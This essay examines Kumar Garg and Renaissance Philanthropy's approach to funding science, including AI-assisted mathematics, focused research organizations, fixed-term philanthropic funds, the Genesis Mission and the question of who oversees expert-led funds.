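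A correct proof may also be of little use if nobody understands it. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao says current AI tools are very opaque about how they reach their results. He argues that a result needs an account of what worked and what didn't to reach the textbooks, where engineers and physicists will look for it. Lean can certify that a proof is correct without providing that account.

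XTX Markets has started to fund explanation as well as proof. Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026) describes a laboratory led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. It will work on the Langlands program, which looks for connections between distant areas of mathematics. The laboratory plans to check its results in Lean, write papers that other mathematicians can follow, and build free interactive tools that help people understand difficult proofs. If AI keeps producing proofs at this rate, donors will probably do more good by funding explanation than by funding another way to find proofs.

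### The future of the profession

Garg wanted to make working mathematicians more productive, but some of them now worry about the future of their profession. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year, fears that the field is in jeopardy, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

Ono is more hopeful. He told Physics Today that AI is not the end of mathematics, and that it may be taking over much of the heavy, routine work. That is close to what Garg had in mind, though Ono now works for a company that builds such tools.

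Garg's argument doesn't depend on how many mathematicians there are. If the goal is useful theorems, a smaller profession that proves more of them is a success. But people still have to review additions to Mathlib, check that formal statements mean what they should, and explain the results. Today's students would normally take those jobs eventually, but they may leave mathematics before anyone offers them one.

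In 2026 the AI for Math Fund advertised ten-week summer fellowships for students with its grant winners, which paid $20,000 to $30,000. That is generous for a summer, but the fellowships do little to improve a student's chance of a permanent post. The fund's ordinary grants last only one or two years.

Garg doesn't appear to have commented publicly on any of this since September 2026. In May he discussed AI and jobs in general with Sarlin and Kornell, in *AI, Jobs, and What Comes Next with Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy*. Forecasters in a project he had helped start expected AI to reduce total US employment by 3.4% by 2035. He called that a "big dislocation" but didn't think it meant people should give up on training. However, a forecast for the whole economy is of little use to a mathematics student, who needs to know whether universities will keep hiring mathematicians once AI can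 prove most of the theorems.

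## Finding the people, money and institutions

Garg told Issues in Science and Technology that the research community already has plenty of good ideas. He thinks the harder part is finding people who can choose among them, organizations that can carry them out and donors who will pay.

### People flow and legibility

Foundations that work on education mostly employ people who know schools. The host of aiEDU Studios asked Garg how such foundations could keep up with AI. Garg replied that they have a "people flow" problem, meaning that people at the forefront of the technology seldom reach decision-making positions at funders.

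Part of the cause is that education, like biology, has its own standard for who can speak with authority, in this case years spent in classrooms or school systems. Garg thinks education has good reasons for this standard, but the people who meet it seldom have a feel for where the technology is going. The technology's fast pace makes this worse. Many people know roughly how things stand in a slow-moving field, but only a few do in a fast-moving one, and everyone else repeats some version of what those few have said.

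Those few also struggle to explain their ideas. An expert may sense that a tool would open up a field, yet a written proposal for it would sound arcane. Garg calls this a legibility problem and sees it on the judging panels of Renaissance's annual competition for education tools. When technical judges get excited about a voice project, other judges ask how it will matter to teachers. The technical judges admit they don't know but think it could become the next big standard.

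Garg tells donors that "this is not about learning. This is about recruiting." A foundation employee who reads up on AI will be better informed, but probably won't have ideas as good as someone who works on it obsessively. Garg's model is DARPA, the US military's agency for ambitious research. He says it prints a program manager's last day on their badge when they start. When a new subject becomes important, DARPA can bring in a new person instead of retraining an existing one.

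Even with recruiting, a donor who can't judge an idea has to judge the expert instead, and experts may overrate their own specialty. An idea that is hard to explain may also be a bad one. A record of past results would help donors choose, but Garg complains that nobody can name the ten best program officers in America.

Recruiting also doesn't create more people who know both AI and a science. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) covers a February meeting of more than 400 people from universities and science philanthropy. Participants described a critical shortage of research software engineers, who help scientists use AI and supercomputers, and wanted joint training and clear careers for these engineers. With so few available, projects often hire them away from one another. Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) does train some people itself, through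 an accelerator that teaches scientists to lead large research programs, and reports that fellows have gone on to Google DeepMind and SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation.

### The fast-vaccine program

Garg's main example of an expert with a hard-to-sell idea is Dan Wattendorf, who ran a vaccine program at DARPA. In the version Garg told aiEDU, Wattendorf pointed out in 2011 that a new vaccine took 12 years to develop and asked what the military would do if a pandemic shut down the world. He wanted to cut the time to between 6 and 12 months. One of his approaches used mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein.

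When Ebola broke out, Congress was preparing an emergency spending bill, and Tom Kalil, Garg's boss at the White House, asked DARPA whether it had anything relevant. Kalil spoke to Wattendorf and proposed money for mRNA. The other science agencies said no because they thought the technology was too speculative to help with the outbreak. White House staff spent a weekend persuading them, and the bill included the money. The agencies were right that mRNA wouldn't help against Ebola, but Garg says the investment made a huge difference in 2020.

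The public record supports the outline of Garg's account. DARPA awarded Moderna up to $25 million for mRNA work in 2013. US regulators authorized the company's COVID vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence and within Wattendorf's target. Garg puts the Ebola crisis in 2015, but Congress passed the emergency money in December 2014. The dispute between the agencies is harder to check. Garg worked in the office at the time, but he is describing a victory for the man who later became his co-founder.

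DARPA was also only one contributor. In 2005, years before Wattendorf's pitch, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published the work that made mRNA vaccines practical and later won them a Nobel Prize. Moderna also raised far more from investors than from DARPA. The program probably sped up the vaccines' development, but nobody can say by how much.

One success shows that a project most reviewers rejected can be hugely successful, but not how often that happens. Estimating that would require knowing how many equally confident DARPA managers ran programs that failed, and how many speculative ideas the agencies were right to turn down.

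The story also doesn't quite support Garg's advice. The people who opposed the mRNA funding were from science agencies, so bringing in experts would not have settled the argument. Kalil was a policy official, not a vaccine scientist, and he learned enough from talking to Wattendorf to back him. That suggests donors still need to learn at least enough about a subject to decide which expert to believe.

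### Projects too big for one laboratory

Garg told ChinaTalk in 2024 that university researchers usually build a laboratory around several related projects of their own. Working together on one very large problem takes a different structure, which a grant to a single investigator doesn't pay for. Participants at the Department of Energy's meeting said tenure rules also favor individual achievement over teamwork.

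Kratsios (2026), who now heads Garg's old White House office, agrees. His July report to President Trump, *Science*, describes a doctoral student in quantum computing who designs experiments around the laboratory's equipment rather than the most important questions. The same student could raise tens of millions of dollars for a start-up, but would then have to produce revenue within five years. Neither route suits a problem that needs a large team and has no early customers.

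The focused research organization, the kind of temporary team that develops Lean, is meant to fill that gap. Its members share one project, so they don't each need a separate project to publish. Garg worked with Eric Schmidt to create Convergent Research, which helps set up these organizations. Adam Marblestone, who leads Convergent Research, at first got general comments on a paper about the idea. Once a few organizations had funding, scientists could see what one looked like, and by 2024 Marblestone had a list of 300 proposals.

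The list is good evidence that many researchers have projects that don't fit a university laboratory. It doesn't show whether those projects would succeed, or whether a focused research organization would do better than several universities given the same money. The ChinaTalk host's example, OpenAI, isn't useful evidence here because it is neither temporary nor limited to one tool.

Scientists who join also need a new job when the organization closes. Garg wants to make these careers as familiar as founding a start-up, which could make recruiting easier. It would help more if universities counted the work when hiring.

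### How a philanthropic fund works

A philanthropic fund supports many projects instead of one team. Renaissance writes down a goal to reach in three to five years and recruits an expert in the field to run the fund and decide which grants to make. Donors are roughly like limited partners, who put money into a fund and leave the decisions to its manager. They can meet the researchers and follow the strategy, but the work continues if they lose interest for six months. Renaissance charges each fund for the staff and support it provides. Garg told ChinaTalk in June 2025 that the cost varies, but did not give a figure.

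His clearest example is a fund for geologic hydrogen, a possible fuel that occurs naturally underground. Companies consider it too speculative. The fund can pay for underground maps, early pilot wells and estimates of what production would cost. Industry should take over if the results are good, and otherwise everyone will know not to pursue it.

When Garg started, people warned him that donors were obsessed with control. He thinks that impression comes from donors who are already active. Many other rich people, he says, are busy and afraid of getting stuck. They might hire staff and then want to change direction, or give a researcher one grant and later get a request to double it. A fund avoids both problems. It doesn't suit donors who already know exactly what they want to pay for, and Renaissance often tells them to go elsewhere.

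Garg also claims that a fixed term makes failure visible. A foundation may spend two and a half years planning a program, hire a director and announce the program. If circumstances then change, closing it looks chaotic, so staff keep the name and quietly change the contents. Garg calls the donor's resulting unhappiness "portfolio regret". Nobody can say whether such a program worked, because it never stayed the same long enough. A fund has an end date and a stated goal, so people can tell whether it succeeded or failed.

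This is an advantage only when the goal is precise. Renaissance's middle-school math program has measurable targets for cost and results, so it would be clear if the program missed them. *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026), from Renaissance's Open Source for Science Fund, announced $10.1 million over two years for 18 life-science projects, to support widely used software and add new capabilities. That money may be well spent, but it is hard to say what result would count as failure.

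The claim is also largely untested. Renaissance launched in 2024, so even a three-year fund it started then won't finish before 2027. A fund's leader also has a reason to choose an easy goal or describe the outcome generously, because their next job may depend on the result. An outside evaluator would make Garg's claim much more convincing.

### How much money the model has raised

When ChinaTalk's host asked about cuts to federal science budgets, Garg said, "There's no world in which philanthropy fills the gap." He estimates that the US government spends about $200 billion a year on research and development, roughly ten times what philanthropy spends on research.

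Renaissance Philanthropy's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) says the organization "catalyzed" more than $214 million in its first year. By May 2026 the total was $533 million, with $268 million for its own programs and funds and $265 million for other organizations. That averages about $267 million a year, or 0.13% of federal spending.

The sum is impressive for a two-year-old nonprofit, but it doesn't measure discoveries. Words like "catalyzed" also don't show how much the donors would have given anyway. Since Garg aims to bring in new donors, a better test would be how much of the money came from people who had never funded science before.

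The money for a much larger effort exists. Renaissance puts the combined wealth of the world's billionaires at $20 trillion, and 1% of that is $200 billion. Garg's limit therefore comes more from how little rich people give than from how much they have. He cites a study of 2,000 wealthy families that gave away less than 2%. But science would have to compete with every other cause for any increase in giving.

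The ChinaTalk host asked Garg why he doesn't spend all his time lobbying for research budgets instead. Garg agreed that advocacy has a very high return, but said he chose to recruit new donors because almost nobody else was doing it. A campaign that raised federal research spending by 1% would add $2 billion a year, almost four times what Renaissance has raised or directed in two years. But many groups already lobby for science, so one more might change very little.

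### Google's AI for Science challenge

Renaissance also helps other donors choose projects. In February 2026, Google opened a $30 million competition, funded by its charitable arm Google.org, for research using AI in health and environmental science (Google, 2026). Renaissance Philanthropy describes itself as a partner, and ESG News' *Google Launches $30M AI for Science Initiative* lists it among the outside reviewers. Johnson (2026) announced awards totaling $36 million on October 14 in *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*.

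The average award is about $2.1 million, well below the cost of the mid-scale projects that Garg says go unfunded. Several winners are building resources that other scientists could use. According to *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge*, the University of Toronto will create an open dataset for designing drugs from peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The University of Cape Town will map variation in the African genes that affect how people process medicines.

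Winners are also eligible for six months of free help from Google's staff, which addresses Garg's complaint that scientists can't find people who understand AI. Six months may be too short, because participants at the Department of Energy's meeting recommended placing AI specialists with scientists for one to two years.

Testing AI predictions in the laboratory is another large cost. Dorothy Chou of Google DeepMind told Kalil that each experiment can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that funders neglect this step. At that price, a $2.1 million grant would pay for only a handful of tests. Chou also suggested a shared database of negative results, which would be a good project for donors to fund because few researchers can advance their careers with failed experiments.

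### Whether scientists lack computing power

In his interviews with aiEDU, Issues in Science and Technology and ChinaTalk in June 2025, Garg says there is a shortage of people and money for applying AI models. He doesn't list computing power as a bottleneck or argue in these interviews that scientists lack access to it. He mentions it mainly as something AI companies spend heavily on.

The Department of Energy's participants partly support him. They said that in many fields the bottleneck is good data that AI can use, not computing power. But they also said that universities often lack processors and storage, and that the department's supercomputers are too hard to access for exploratory work. These are opinions, which department staff summarized using AI tools, so they don't show how common these problems are.

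Whether computing power matters probably depends on the scientist's work. A laboratory that uses a company's existing model benefits from falling token prices. One that wants to train its own model on brain recordings or climate data needs many processors for weeks or months, and cheaper tokens don't help with that. Garg wants donors to pay for more datasets, so he should expect more laboratories to run into this problem.

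### The White House report and the Genesis Mission

Garg and Kratsios served presidents of different parties, but they want many of the same changes.

| Question | Garg | Kratsios |
|---|---|---|
| Who should tackle problems too big for one laboratory? | Focused research organizations | X-Labs, which are temporary teams of scientists and engineers |
| Who should choose the projects? | An expert who runs a fund | Program managers with more freedom, and scientists who pass on grants to others |
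| How should funders learn what works? | Judge each fund when its term ends | Run controlled experiments on ways of awarding grants |
| What holds back AI in science? | Too few people and too little money for applications | Outdated institutions, unreliable findings and weak infrastructure |

The controlled experiments improve on Garg's proposal. When a fund ends, an agency can see whether the fund met its goal, but not whether an ordinary review panel would have done better with the same money. The agency could find out by randomly assigning similar applications to the two methods.

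Kratsios puts more emphasis than Garg does on paperwork, which takes up nearly half of researchers' working hours, according to the report. The report also calls for some institutes to give scientists long-term stability to work on basic questions, which Garg's three-to-five-year funds don't offer. Kratsios argues that research spending has grown while scientific productivity has slowed, whereas Garg said in June 2025 that science faced "devastating" cuts and that it would be a net loss if the government stopped playing its part.

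The government is now also funding uses of AI on a scale no donor has matched. The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by combining AI with supercomputers, instruments and data. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that agencies have committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications.

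This changes Garg's case in two ways. If the projects shared the $5 billion equally, each would get about $18 million, in the middle of the mid-scale range, so projects of that size now have at least one large funder. And more than 5,000 applications are hard to reconcile with his picture of a nearly empty field, although many applicants may lack the mix of skills he is looking for. The agencies rejected about 94% of the applications. Donors could look among these for good projects that need money, which would be cheaper than starting a new search.

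### Who the experts answer to

A fund that gives one expert control over millions of dollars answers to few people. DARPA's managers also have great freedom, but Congress can question the agency and cut its budget. In Renaissance's model, even the donors give up control, so the main check is that they can refuse to pay for another fund.

Garg came closest to answering this when he explained to ChinaTalk why donors trust Renaissance. "When we screw up, it's on us," he said, adding that his staff put their own legitimacy behind their work. Fixed terms should also help if they expose failure as he expects.

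That is a reasonable answer to donors, who can take their money elsewhere, but a weaker one to people who live with the results and had no say in them. This hardly matters for mathematics software, where a bad grant mostly wastes a donor's money. It matters more for Renaissance's Arctic Stabilization Initiative, which is developing ways to intervene in the climate. If one of those interventions were used and went wrong, it could harm people who had never heard of the fund. Projects like that need public oversight before anyone tries them outdoors, however good the expert in charge.
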